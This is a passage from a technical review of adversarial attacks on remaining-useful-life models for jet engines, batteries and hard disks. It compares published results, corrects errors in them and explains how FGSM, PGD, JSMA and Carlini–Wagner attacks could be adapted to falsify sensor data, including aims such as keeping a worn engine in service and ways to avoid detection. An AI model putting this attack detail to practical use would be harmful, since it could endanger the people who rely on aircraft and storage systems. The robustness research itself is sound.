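| Largest error in either direction | (*f*(*x′*) − *y*)² |
| Highest estimated RUL | *f*(*x′*) |
| Lowest estimated RUL | −*f*(*x′*) |

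An attacker who wants a worn engine to stay in service would maximize the predicted RUL, and one who wants to cause needless maintenance would minimize it. Neither attack requires the true RUL, so both are more practical against a working machine than FGSM in its usual form, which does. Maximizing the prediction error is mainly useful for measuring how fragile a model is.

Zhou and colleagues also describe a version of the largest-error attack that measures error from the model's own clean prediction, so the attacker doesn't need the true RUL. The gradient of this error is zero at the clean input, which would stop FGSM, but PGD avoids the problem by starting from a random point nearby.

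### Thirty-seven FD001 engines at ε = 0.3

*RobustPdM* (Kundu, Siddique and colleagues, 2023) extended Mode and Hoque's experiments by adding PGD, PGD with restarts and a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the window both forwards and backwards. Mode and Hoque also co-wrote the 2023 paper. Both studies used the same 37 FD001 test engines and set ε to 0.3. Fixed limits often miss a change of this size, but a check against previous readings could catch it. The table gives the RMSEs from the 2023 paper.

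| RMSE in cycles | No attack | FGSM | BIM | PGD | PGD with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 7.92 | 18.35 | 31.23 | 40.94 | 45.38 |
| LSTM | 5.83 | 13.65 | 26.35 | 37.07 | 42.38 |
| GRU | 5.77 | 11.22 | 25.79 | 36.14 | 40.56 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 5.81 | 12.77 | 26.23 | 36.97 | 41.03 |

The attacks rank in the same order of strength for every network. On the GRU, FGSM's single step caused an error of 11.22 cycles, and BIM, which recomputes the gradient at each step, more than doubled that to 25.79. This is strong evidence that the linear approximation already fails at ε = 0.3, because FGSM and BIM would cause the same error on a linear model.

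Which network looks weakest depends on whether error is measured in cycles or relative to the error without an attack. The CNN has the largest error in cycles in every column, including the one without an attack. PGD with restarts multiplies the CNN's error by 5.7, compared with 7.0 to 7.3 for the other three networks. A maintenance planner should care more about the error in cycles, which differs by less than 5 between the best and worst networks under this attack.

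Error grows less than proportionally with the attack budget. Kundu and colleagues also attacked the GRU at ε = 1.3, a little over four times the original budget of 0.3. RMSE rose to 32.78 under FGSM, about three times its value at the original budget, and to 82.89 under PGD with restarts, about twice its value at the original budget. These results show how the network behaves, but an attack this large could not pass unnoticed, because a change of 1.3 is larger than a sensor's entire range in the training data.

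### What happened to individual engines

The two papers also give the CNN's estimates for two engines.

| Estimated RUL in cycles | Engine 33 | Engine 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 125 | 132 |
| FGSM | 176 | 97 |
| BIM | 250 | 78 |
| PGD | 234 | 70 |
| PGD with restarts | 239 | 75 |

The same four attacks raised the estimate for engine 33 and lowered the estimate for engine 4. The squared-error objective would produce this result if the CNN's original estimate was slightly too high for engine 33 and slightly too low for engine 4. An attacker who wanted engine 4 to miss its maintenance would have failed with any of these attacks and needed the highest-RUL objective instead.

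The attacks rank differently by strength on these two engines than in the RMSE table. BIM moved engine 33's estimate further than either form of PGD. On engine 4, PGD with restarts had less effect than plain PGD, although it keeps the most damaging of many attempts. A different random start could explain one such case. Still, an attack does not necessarily find the worst perturbation within the budget.

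Both papers also follow engine 17 through its life. The GRU's estimate stayed almost constant until cycle 104 under FGSM, 129 under BIM, 140 under PGD and 145 under PGD with restarts, then began to fall. Mode and Hoque point out that an engineer could take the flat line as a sign of a healthy engine. The danger is greater for models trained on capped targets, because their estimates normally begin with a plateau and then decline. A longer plateau makes wear appear to start late, which is harder to recognise as false than a sudden jump. The CNN's estimates kept their usual downward trend under attack but were far from the correct values from the start.

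To produce such a curve on a real engine, the attacker has to perturb overlapping windows, in which each reading reappears at a different position. If the attacker computes a new perturbation for each window, the same reading may need to be 0.3 too high in one and 0.3 too low in the next. An attacker who controls the model's input can supply both values, but one who falsifies the sensor's signal or the stored record can give each reading only one value. The perturbation then has to work for many windows at once and will probably shift each estimate by less.

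### Errors in the published figures

FGSM raised the CNN's RMSE from 7.92 to 18.35, which is 2.3 times the original, or an increase of about 132%. Mode and Hoque report this as a 231% increase, and they make the same mistake in all their percentages. Under BIM, the RMSE rose by about 294% for the CNN and 350% for the LSTM and GRU, not the printed 394%, 451% and 446%. The 2023 paper confirms this by giving the RMSEs themselves and replacing the percentages with multiples such as "2.3X".

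The comparison above with the 2019 injection study used RMSEs of about 39 and 32 cycles under BIM, based on a literal reading of the 2020 percentages. The correct figures are about 31 and 26 cycles, which strengthen the doubt about the 2019 results.

The single-engine percentages contain a different error. Mode and Hoque describe the changes from 125 to 176 cycles and from 125 to 250 cycles as increases of 14% and 20%, but the correct figures are 41% and 100%. Their percentages understate the attack, since BIM doubled the estimate.

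The 2023 paper's pseudocode for PGD with restarts has two errors. The inner loop should move the readings along the gradient, but it only clips them. The line that sets the starting point multiplies the readings by 2ε and subtracts ε, instead of adding a random change to them. For readings between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.3, this line and the clipping step together lower every reading by exactly 0.3, whatever the model's gradient.

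The researchers cannot have run the algorithm as printed. It contains no randomness, so every restart would produce the same window, and PGD would have the same RMSE with and without restarts. The reported values differ by 4 to 5 cycles. The code probably included a gradient step and a random start that the pseudocode omits. If so, the paper doesn't reliably describe the attack that produced its largest errors. It also gives different numbers of restarts (20, 30 and 100) for different figures.

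The stated step size also raises doubts about the PGD results. Kundu and colleagues list the same settings for PGD as for BIM, 100 steps of 0.003. With these settings, a reading that starts at the wrong edge of its budget can get no further than its true value. In the linear example, with the steps scaled down to match an ε of 0.01, BIM would shift the estimate by 11.2 cycles and PGD by only about 8.4 on average. A random start can help on a real network, but Kundu and colleagues describe its benefit over BIM as minor. Their PGD results are nevertheless 31% to 41% higher than their BIM results. The FGSM and BIM figures are therefore more dependable than the PGD figures. They appear in both papers, but the papers share authors, data and networks, so the second appearance is not independent confirmation.

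The claimed advantage over earlier attacks also varies within the 2023 paper. It is twofold in the conclusion, threefold in the abstract and fourfold in the discussion. At ε = 0.3, the RMSE under PGD with restarts is 2.5 to 3.6 times that under FGSM but only about 1.5 times that under BIM.

### Large errors from a much smaller budget

The experiment by Zhou and colleagues is more worrying than those at ε = 0.3, because the changes to the inputs were much smaller. They attacked an LSTM that took in 50-cycle windows of all 21 FD001 sensors and the three operating settings. The attacker could alter only the sensor readings. Each attack used 50 steps of PGD with a budget between 0.02 and 0.10. Without an attack, the model's mean absolute error was 13.4 cycles.

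| ε | Largest-error attack | Highest-RUL attack | Lowest-RUL attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 34.2 |
| 0.04 | 59.6 | 59.4 | 46.2 |
| 0.06 | 68.4 | 66.9 | 52.2 |
| 0.08 | 70.7 | 71.4 | 55.9 |
| 0.10 | 73.1 | 75.3 | 58.2 |

At ε = 0.02, the attack changes the compressor outlet temperature from sensor 2 by at most 0.07 degrees, about a fifth of the standard deviation of its ordinary noise, but the average error rose by 33.7 cycles. Across the 1,050 readings that the attacker could alter, this increase implies an average derivative of at least 1.6 cycles per unit, so the derivative of 1 in the linear example is realistic for this network.

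The errors were larger when the attacker aimed for a high estimate than for a low one, and the largest-error attack also produced more overprediction than underprediction. This is partly because, if estimates cannot fall below zero, an engine with 20 cycles left can be underestimated by at most 20 cycles, while nothing in the data limits an overestimate.

The table also shows that PGD does not always find the worst case. At the two largest budgets, the highest-RUL attack caused larger errors than the attack meant to cause the largest error in either direction. On some engines, the second attack probably found a moderate underestimate and missed a larger overestimate. Results from such attacks are minimum estimates of a model's weakness, because a better search could reveal a larger error.

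These errors are hard to reconcile with those of Kundu and colleagues. RMSE is never smaller than mean absolute error, so Zhou and colleagues' LSTM had an RMSE of at least 47.1 cycles at ε = 0.02. The strongest attack in the 2023 paper raised an LSTM's RMSE to only 42.38, with a budget 15 times as large. The two studies used different engines, windows and training methods, which may explain some of the difference. Zhou and colleagues also kept the seven flat sensors that other studies drop, which is another possible factor. Training gives a network little reason to adjust the weights on an input that never varies, so those weights may stay close to their random starting values. An attacker can then shift the network's predictions by changing those sensors' readings. Dropping the seven sensors would prevent this without reducing accuracy.

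Zhou and colleagues also trained two classifiers on the same data. The accuracy of the first, which predicts whether an engine has 15 cycles or fewer left, fell from 94.6% to 55.9% at ε = 0.02 and to 2.2% at ε = 0.10. The accuracy of the second, which classifies engines as steady, degrading or critical, fell from 82.8% to 58.1% at ε = 0.02 but hardly changed as ε increased further, which the researchers interpret as greater robustness.

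A weakness in the attack could also explain the plateau. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so a perfect attack can never become weaker as ε grows. But the three-way classifier's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 58.1% between the last two budgets. The attack may have stalled because a very confident classifier has derivatives close to zero, which give PGD no useful direction. If so, the classifier may be no safer than the other one.

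### More networks and harder data

Gungor and colleagues extended the attacks beyond FD001 to the other three parts of C-MAPSS and to 27 lithium-ion batteries run to the end of their lives. They tested ten networks with FGSM, BIM, MIM and a fourth attack they call robust optimisation, which they describe as replacing each window with its FGSM version. The budget was 0.1. They divided each network's RMSE under attack by its RMSE without attack and averaged this ratio over the four attacks.

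| RMSE under attack ÷ RMSE without attack | FD001 | FD002 | FD004 | Batteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 5.2 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| Simple recurrent network | 5.3 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| LSTM | 5.7 | 7.9 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| CNN | 20.6 | 72.0 | 12.5 | 22.6 |
| CNN and LSTM combined | 8.0 | 120.3 | 86.2 | 27.2 |

Recurrent networks were the most robust on every dataset, and adding a convolutional branch to an LSTM made it more vulnerable. This conflicts with the results of Kundu and colleagues, whose CNN had a smaller average ratio than their GRU (4.3 against 4.9) at three times the budget. The CNNs had different designs, so vulnerability may depend more on a network's details than on whether it uses convolution.

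The highest ratios imply errors so large that a planner would immediately reject the estimate. If the combined network's ordinary RMSE on FD002 were 20 cycles, a ratio of 120 would mean an error of 2,400 cycles, over six times the life of the longest-lived training engine in that set. An attacker would do better to aim for a moderate shift, which a network with a ratio of 5 could produce.

Gungor and colleagues found MIM the strongest attack and BIM the weakest. That ranking comes from their combined models and the best single network on each dataset, so it does not directly contradict Kundu and colleagues, who found BIM much stronger than FGSM. Gungor and colleagues also set BIM's step size to ε divided by the number of steps, which leaves some of the budget unused whenever a derivative changes sign. Momentum makes the steps reverse direction less often, which may explain much of MIM's advantage.

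### Hard disks, batteries and bearings

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Krishan, Mohapatra and colleagues (2024) attacked a model that predicts how many days a hard disk has left. They used nine years of the storage company Backblaze's records on one Seagate disk model. The prediction model covers only the last five days before failure, and its RMSE without an attack was 0.0715 days, or less than two hours. FGSM raised the RMSE to as much as 0.298 days and BIM to 0.361.

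These are increases of 317% and 405%, and this time the percentages are correct. But the RMSE under the stronger attack was still less than nine hours. The same model had an RMSE of 0.85 days (about 20 hours) on its validation data during development, more than twice as high. The percentages are large mainly because the model's error on the test data was unusually low before the attacks.

The study also shows why attack budgets should be compared relative to the scale of the data. Krishan and colleagues rescaled the disk data to run from 0 to 255, so their budgets of 3 to 11 correspond to 0.012 to 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. They describe the model as inherently robust to smaller budgets because an ε between 0.05 and 0.2 raised the error by less than 5%, but an ε of 0.2 is less than a thousandth of the disk data's range. In their other experiment, on household electricity data scaled from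 0 to 1, the same ε is a fifth of the range, and FGSM raised the error by 298%. The two results therefore do not show that the disk model is more robust than the electricity model.

More recent work has concentrated on batteries, usually on their state of health, which compares a battery's present capacity with its capacity when new. State of health is related to RUL but describes the battery's current condition rather than the time until failure. *Adversarial defense for battery state-of-health prediction models* (Mohammadi and Sohn, 2025) uses FGSM to generate corrupted data for such models. Zheng, Li and colleagues warn in *Adversarial training defense strategy for lithium-ion batteries state of health estimation* that a manipulated estimate could make a battery storage system unsafe.

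In July 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported on ReLASA, an attack that its developers tested on GRU, LSTM and other battery models, using a public MIT dataset and data from their own cell tests. ReLASA adapted better to different models than PGD-based attacks did, and it better balanced shifting the estimate against avoiding detection. The researchers judged stealth by whether the altered data remained statistically plausible, consistent over time and physically possible. This test is stricter than a limit on how much each reading can change. FGSM, BIM and PGD can stay within such a limit and still produce a pattern of readings that no real battery or engine would.

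The evidence on bearings concerns fault diagnosis. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities* (2021) found that FGSM with an ε of 0.03 could make models confuse faults in a bearing's balls, inner ring and outer ring. A wrong diagnosis could lead to the wrong repair, but the result does not show how far an attack would shift an estimate of the bearing's remaining life.

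The range of attacks on RUL models has changed little since 2023. In November 2026, *ConfGuard* still listed variants of FGSM, BIM and PGD, along with universal perturbations, as the existing attacks. These experiments mostly used CNNs and recurrent networks, so they don't show how well the attacks work on the transformers in some newer RUL systems, although transformers also have gradients that an attacker could use. If a system instead sends plots of sensor data to a commercial model such as Gemini, an outsider cannot compute the gradient directly because the model's operator does not publish its parameters.

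## Attacks that change few readings or make the smallest change

In the gradient attacks described so far, the attacker may change each reading by up to ε and looks for the largest shift in the estimate. In two other families of attack, the attacker first chooses how far to shift the estimate, then looks for a way to do it by changing the fewest readings or by making the smallest overall change.

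*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which alters few inputs. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced an attack that keeps the total change small. Both attacks target image classifiers, which output a score for every class, so an attacker has to adapt them to a model that outputs a single number.

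### Three ways to add 20 cycles

The linear model from the previous section uses 80 cycles of readings from 14 sensors, and its estimate rises by 1 cycle for each unit added to any of the 1,120 readings. To raise the estimate by 20 cycles, an attacker must make changes that add up to 20 units, which can be divided among the readings in many ways. The last column converts each change to degrees on sensor 2, the compressor outlet temperature.

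| Readings altered | Change to each | Sum of squared changes | Change on sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,120 | 0.018 | 0.36 | 0.06 °R |
| All 80 from one sensor | 0.25 | 5 | 0.83 °R |
| 40 selected readings | 0.5 | 10 | 1.7 °R |

Ordinary noise on sensor 2 has a standard deviation of about 0.30 degrees. An attack that changes every reading needs to shift each one by only a fifth of that. Changing only the 40 selected readings shifts each by more than five standard deviations, which would show up as spikes on a plot. Changing one whole sensor shifts each of its readings by less than three standard deviations, but the error lasts for 80 cycles, so a check on averages would easily catch it.

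Altering only a few readings therefore makes an attack easier to see if all readings matter equally. Such an attack can be hard to see when the model relies heavily on those few. Suppose 40 readings have a derivative of 10 instead of 1. Changing only those 40 by 0.05 each adds 20 cycles to the prediction, and 0.05 is 0.17 degrees on sensor 2, well within the noise.

### How JSMA chooses inputs

The Jacobian is a table of derivatives with one row for each output of the model and one column for each input. JSMA uses it to score every input by how much it would help to push the classifier towards a chosen class. For a given input, let

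- *a* be the derivative of the chosen class's output, and
- *b* be the sum of the derivatives of all the other classes' outputs.

The score for raising that input is

score = 0 if *a* < 0 or *b* > 0; otherwise score = *a* × |*b*|

An input scores above zero only if raising it makes the chosen class more likely and the other classes, taken together, less likely. The attacker raises the input with the highest score by a fixed step, recomputes the derivatives and repeats. The attack stops when the classifier outputs the chosen class or the number of altered inputs reaches a limit. To choose inputs to lower, the attacker uses a score with both conditions reversed.

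Few inputs meet both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues searched for pairs of inputs. In their example, one pixel has *a* = 5 and *b* = 0.1, which fails the condition on *b*. Another has *a* = −0.5 and *b* = −6, which fails the condition on *a*. Adding their values gives *a* = 4.5 and *b* = −5.9, which meets both conditions and gives a score of about 26.6.

These numbers are possible only with a classifier's raw scores, before it converts them to probabilities. Probabilities always add up to 1, so when the chosen class gains, the others combined lose the same amount, and *b* is always −*a*. With probabilities, the condition on *b* would be redundant, and the score would rank inputs by the size of *a*.

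On images of handwritten digits, JSMA succeeded 97% of the time and altered 4% of the pixels on average. These results are weak evidence about attacks on engine data, because a digit remains readable when a few pixels turn from black to white, whereas a full-range change on sensor 2 would shift its reading by 3.3 degrees.

### The score for a model with one output

An RUL model outputs one number instead of a score for each class, so its Jacobian is a single row, the gradient. Papernot and colleagues note the same of a small one-output network trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs. With one input held at 1, raising the other from 0.37 to 0.43 moved the output from 0.11 to 0.95. When the response is this steep, an attacker can change the output substantially by slightly changing only one input.

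The original score fails on a model like this because *b* is a sum over no classes, so it equals zero and makes every score zero. The attacker has to drop *b* and both conditions, then rank the readings by the size of their derivatives. To raise the estimate, the attacker increases readings with positive derivatives and decreases those with negative ones. Pairing readings is no longer useful, because it let one reading make up for a condition that the other failed, and those conditions are gone.

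*Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018), a later variant for classifiers, raises some inputs and lowers others in the same attack, and can cap each change at ε. An attack on an engine model needs this flexibility because some of the engine's readings rise with wear while others fall. *Probabilistic Jacobian-Based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020), also for classifiers, multiplies each derivative by the distance the input can still move. For example, a reading of 0.95 with a derivative of 3 can add only 0.15 cycles to the prediction before it reaches its maximum of 1, while a reading of 0.40 with a derivative of 1 can add 0.6.

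With these changes, the attack on an RUL model runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the estimate at the current window.
2. For each reading not yet altered, multiply the size of its derivative by the distance it can still move in the useful direction.
3. Move the reading with the largest product to its limit.
4. Repeat until the estimate has shifted by the desired number of cycles or the number of altered readings reaches the cap.

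### Single readings or a whole sensor

JSMA minimises the number of altered readings, which may come from any sensor. Changing 40 readings spread over 14 sensors would require access to all 14. An intruder who has tampered with only one sensor, or one device on the wiring, needs a different calculation that uses only that sensor's 80 derivatives.

If the intruder can change each reading separately, then for a linear model

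largest shift = ε × (sum of the sizes of the sensor's derivatives)

If the intruder can only add a constant offset, as with a false calibration,

shift = offset × (sum of the sensor's derivatives, with their signs)

If half of a sensor's derivatives are +1 and half are −1, separate changes of 0.3 shift the estimate by 24 cycles, but a constant offset does not shift it. An intruder with a choice of sensors would pick the one with the largest relevant sum. Even then, one sensor has much less influence than all 14 together, which could shift the linear model's estimate by 336 cycles at the same ε.

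A constant offset across the whole window should affect the estimate for longer than a change to a single reading, because the offset has the same value at every position. A single altered reading moves back one position with each new cycle, and the estimate's derivative with respect to it may be smaller there or have the opposite sign. A spike that raises the current estimate could therefore lower a later one.

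An intruder who controls one sensor must still know or guess what the other 13 are reading to calculate the error to add, because in a neural network the derivative for one reading depends on the values of all the others. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) explicitly assumes that the attacker sees every sensor in a simulated chemical plant before making this calculation.

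That assumption in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* fits an intruder who can read all the traffic on a shared network better than someone who has swapped a single sensor.

### The Carlini–Wagner objective

Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the perturbation that minimises

(size of the change) + *c* × *h*(*x′*)

where *h* is zero or less only when the classifier outputs the chosen class, and *c* sets how much reaching that class matters compared with keeping the change small. In the version that measures size by the sum of squared changes,

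*h*(*x′*) = max(highest score of any other class − score of the chosen class, −κ)

With κ = 0, *h* stops falling once the chosen class's score equals the highest score among the other classes. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the chosen class's score exceeds the others by a margin.

For an RUL model, the attacker replaces the gap between classes with the shortfall from a target RUL, *T*:

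minimise (sum of squared changes) + *c* × max(*T* − *f*(*x′*), 0)

If the model estimates 50 cycles and the target is 70, the shortfall starts at 20 and falls to zero once the estimate reaches 70. To lower the estimate, the attacker uses max(*f*(*x′*) − *T*, 0) instead. Like the highest-RUL attack, this attack does not require the true RUL. An attacker who wants a margin, as κ provides for classifiers, can aim for 75 instead of 70.

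For a linear model with equal derivatives, the Carlini–Wagner solution changes every reading by 0.018, as a sign-based attack such as FGSM does. The two attacks give different results when the derivatives differ. If half of the 1,120 readings have a derivative of 1.9 and half have 0.1, FGSM still changes every reading by 0.018 to gain 20 cycles. The Carlini–Wagner solution changes each reading in proportion to its derivative, by about 0.019 for the sensitive half and 0.001 for the rest. This reduces the sum of squared changes from 0.36 to 0.20 but makes the largest single change slightly bigger.

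Rounding would erase many of the smallest changes in real data. Sensor 2's readings have two decimal places, so a change of 0.001 (0.003 degrees) would disappear. Losing these changes would barely weaken the attack in this example, because all 560 of them together contribute less than 0.1 cycles.

### Searching for *c*

If *c* is too small, the attack keeps the changes too small to reach the target. In the linear example with equal derivatives, the best change to each reading is *c*/2 until the estimate reaches the target. A *c* of 0.02 therefore raises each reading by 0.01 and the estimate by 11.2 cycles, which is 8.8 cycles short of the target. The estimate reaches the target when *c* is about 0.036.

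An attacker can find the smallest perturbation that reaches the target by repeatedly halving the search interval. Starting with the interval from 0 to 0.1, the attacker tries 0.05, which succeeds, and then 0.025, which gains 14 cycles and falls short. The attacker next tries 0.0375, which succeeds, and then 0.03125, which gains 17.5 cycles and also falls short. The search continues in the narrowing interval, and the attacker keeps the smallest perturbation that succeeded.

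A larger *c* would give the same answer in the linear example, but not always in a real network. Carlini and Wagner found that when *c* is large, the first steps move in whichever direction closes the gap fastest, almost regardless of the size of the change. The search can then settle on a larger perturbation than necessary. Even a careful search can miss the true minimum, so its result shows that a change of a certain size is enough but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

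### Keeping readings in range

The altered readings should also stay between 0 and 1, the range seen in training. Clipping them after every step can interfere with optimisers that use momentum, and building the clipping into the objective can leave a reading stuck beyond its limit, where the derivative is zero. Carlini and Wagner avoid both problems with a change of variable:

*x′* = ½ × (tanh(*w*) + 1)

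The tanh function lies between −1 and 1, so *x′* lies between 0 and 1 for any *w*. A *w* of 0 gives a reading of 0.5, a *w* of 1 gives 0.88, and a *w* of 3 gives 0.998. The attacker adjusts *w* freely and converts it back into a reading at the end.

The limits come from the training engines, and a healthy test engine can produce a reading slightly outside them. The formula cannot reproduce such a reading, so it would alter it even when no change is useful. An attacker can substitute other limits:

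*x′* = low + (high − low) × ½ × (tanh(*w*) + 1)

Setting the limits at ε below and above the true reading adds a perturbation budget. As with PGD, the altered window may still be one that no real engine would produce.

### Computing cost

Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of *c* for each image, with 10,000 optimisation steps for each. The table compares this with the other attacks, using the BIM and PGD settings given earlier.

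| Attack on one window | Gradient calculations |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 |
| JSMA, 40 readings altered one at a time | 40 |
| BIM, 100 steps | 100 |
| PGD, 30 restarts of 100 steps | 3,000 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 20 values of *c* | 200,000 |

JSMA takes less computation on an RUL model than on a classifier, because a classifier needs a row of derivatives for every class. The Carlini–Wagner figure is on the high side, since 1,000 steps per value usually came close to the final result in the image tests. Another version of the Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the number of altered inputs. It runs the squared-change attack, freezes the inputs that matter least and repeats with the rest, which takes more computation. Combey and colleagues found their JSMA variants more than 50 times faster than this version on small colour photographs, although the Carlini–Wagner attack altered fewer pixels.

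In *GENADA*, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) train a separate network to produce a perturbation in one pass, within a fixed budget, to avoid the computation time of iterative attacks on time-series classifiers. Speed matters less against an engine model that makes one prediction per cycle. If each gradient calculation took a millisecond, the full Carlini–Wagner search would finish in 200 seconds, so computation time is weak protection for a machine whose readings arrive once per flight.

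### No RUL tests found

No known study tests JSMA or the Carlini–Wagner attack on an RUL model, although an engineering journal may have published one. *ConfGuard*'s November 2026 review of attacks on RUL models mentions neither. *DODEM* (Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli, 2023) used only FGSM, BIM and MIM against C-MAPSS models. *RES-HD* (Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli, 2022) used the same three attacks and robust optimisation against a bearing-fault classifier.

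The closest RUL experiment on a few sensors is the injection test in *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning* (2019), which altered three sensors but did not use the gradient to choose them or calculate the false values. Because the stated size of the changes is in doubt, the test cannot show how few sensors an attacker needs to alter.

### Tests on fault diagnosis

Fault-diagnosis models also read windows of sensor data, but they output a type of fault. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024) tested six attacks, including Carlini–Wagner, on three networks that diagnose faults in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant. Each window held 32 time steps from 52 sensors, or 1,664 readings. Before the attacks, the networks, one of them a GRU, identified 89% to 91% of cases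 correctly. Accuracy fell markedly at budgets below 0.05 standard deviations.

The researchers capped every change at ε to compare the six attacks. Their Carlini–Wagner results therefore show how often the attack succeeds within that limit, which PGD already measures, rather than the smallest change that succeeds. The researchers also cannot have used the printed formula, which subtracts the predicted class's number from the true class's number. Class numbers do not vary smoothly with the readings, so the gradient could not guide the attack. The code presumably compared class scores, as the original method does.

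*One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense* (Zhuo, Shardt and Ge, 2022) tests sparse attacks more directly. The attack can change only one variable, chosen with the help of a Jacobian so that the altered samples don't stand out on a simplified plot of the data. On Tennessee Eastman data it succeeded almost as often as a leading white-box attack that altered every variable, and on a dataset of steel-plate faults it succeeded more often. This is good evidence that changing one variable can be enough to change a diagnosis. However, a diagnosis can change when a sample moves slightly across a decision boundary, while shifting a remaining-life prediction by 20 cycles requires a large change in the output itself.

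*Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) applies JSMA to time series from the sensors and actuators of SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. An actuator such as a valve may have only a few possible states, so a change that is small on a normalised scale could produce a value that matches none of them. This is less of a problem for the C-MAPSS sensors, which mostly vary continuously.

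### A regression test on brain signals

The best evidence that the Carlini–Wagner attack works on a model with one numerical output comes from outside engineering. In *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019) attacked models that estimate a driver's drowsiness or a person's reaction time from electrical signals from the scalp. They used the shortfall objective described above, except that they minimised the square root of the summed squares. For comparison, they adapted an iterative version of FGSM to the same target.

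The drowsiness data came from 15 people and the reaction-time data from 17. The researchers attacked a linear model and a small neural network with two hidden layers. They counted an attack as successful if it raised the estimate by at least 0.2, which is about 1.5 times the RMSE of the network trained and tested on the same drivers. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded in more than 99% of cases. Random noise of similar or greater size never succeeded and left the average estimate unchanged.

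The table gives the average size of the successful changes to the neural network's inputs, measured as the square root of the summed squares.

| Estimate and test | Carlini–Wagner | Iterative FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness, same person | 0.59 | 1.73 |
| Drowsiness, new person | 0.40 | 1.34 |
| Reaction time, same person | 3.70 | 7.84 |
| Reaction time, new person | 0.53 | 2.31 |

Carlini–Wagner needed a quarter to a half as much change as iterative FGSM. The gap is partly due to iterative FGSM overshooting, as it raised the average estimate in the first row by 0.25 rather than 0.20. Even scaled down to match, its change would be more than twice as large as Carlini–Wagner's. The measure also favours Carlini–Wagner, which minimises that same quantity. The ranking could be different if the attacks were compared by the largest change to any single value.

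The models were much simpler than the networks in RUL studies, and they did not make successive predictions from overlapping windows. The experiment shows that the adapted objective works, but its results cannot be used to predict how small a change would shift an engine's estimate by 20 cycles.

The PGD attack by Zhou and colleagues altered 1,050 FD001 readings by at most 0.02 each and raised an LSTM's average error by 33.7 cycles. The total size of the change was therefore at most 0.65 (√1,050 × 0.02), close to the 0.60 of the linear example. Wherever the attack shifted an estimate by 20 cycles or more, the smallest change needed for a 20-cycle shift should be no larger than 0.65. The attack gives no similar limit on the number of readings or sensors, because it altered every sensor at once.

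## Attacks prepared in advance or made without access to the model

The usual gradient attack alters every reading in a complete window at once, but a working machine produces its readings one cycle at a time. With an 80-cycle window, the reading from cycle 150 contributes to the 80 predictions from cycle 150 to cycle 229, at a different position in the window each time.

An attack computed separately for each window can require up to 80 different values for the same reading. It also depends on future readings. For example, the best change to cycle 150 for the prediction at cycle 229 depends on the readings from cycles 151 to 229.

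Whether these obstacles matter depends on where the attacker alters the readings.

| Point of attack | Attacker sees the whole window first | Attacker can give a reading a new value for each prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Model's input, in the edge computer | Yes | Yes |
| Stored record, in a single break-in | Yes | No |
| Sensor or network link | No | No |

An intruder in the edge computer can use FGSM, BIM and PGD unchanged. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (2023) treats this as a separate case, in which the intruder can alter each item anew for every window that contains it. An intruder who rewrites the stored record just before a prediction can also use the standard attacks, but only for that prediction. The altered readings stay in the record and may push later estimates in the wrong direction.

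An intruder on the network link has the hardest task. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes this task for time-series classifiers. The attacker has seen the readings up to time *t* and must choose the change for time *t* + *d* + 1, where *d* is the delay in processing the data and sending out the change. With a delay of 2, an attacker who has seen the readings up to cycle 150 must choose the change for cycle 153. If an engine reports once per flight, the attacker has plenty of time for computation, so the missing later readings are a bigger problem than the delay.

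An attack is weaker if each reading must have the same value in every window that contains it. Suppose the derivative for one reading is +1 in 50 of its 80 windows and −1 in the other 30. If the attacker could choose the sign of a 0.01 change separately for each window, every estimate would rise by 0.01 cycles, for a total of 0.80 cycles over the 80 predictions. A single change of +0.01 raises 50 estimates and lowers 30, for a net increase of 0.20 cycles, a quarter as much.

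### Perturbations that stay consistent over time

Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, build this restriction into the attack. They assign one change to each time step and choose its direction from a sum:

gradient for time *t* = sum, over all windows containing *t*, of the derivative of that window's error with respect to the reading at *t*

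In the example above, the sum is 50 − 30 = +20, so the attack raises the reading. The attacker updates the whole series in small steps with momentum, as in MIM, and cuts every window from the same altered series.

The researchers attacked four forecasting models, using windows of 96 time steps and allowing each reading to change by up to 10% of its value. On data from electricity transformers, the attack raised the models' average squared error by 10.9%. To make MIM consistent, the researchers randomly picked one of the changes it had computed for each time step. This version raised the error by 6.4%. Random picking is a poor way to adapt MIM, so the comparison favours the new method.

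The attack is consistent, but an intruder could not run it live because it requires future data. The sum for one time step includes windows that end up to 95 steps later, and the error in each window depends on the 96 true values after it. Someone altering an old record would have all this data. An attacker who wants to raise an RUL estimate does not need the true values, because the highest-RUL objective does not use them. A live attack would then lack only the later sensor readings, and records from similar engines might provide a usable guess. Su and colleagues tested the attack on electricity and traffic forecasts, not RUL.

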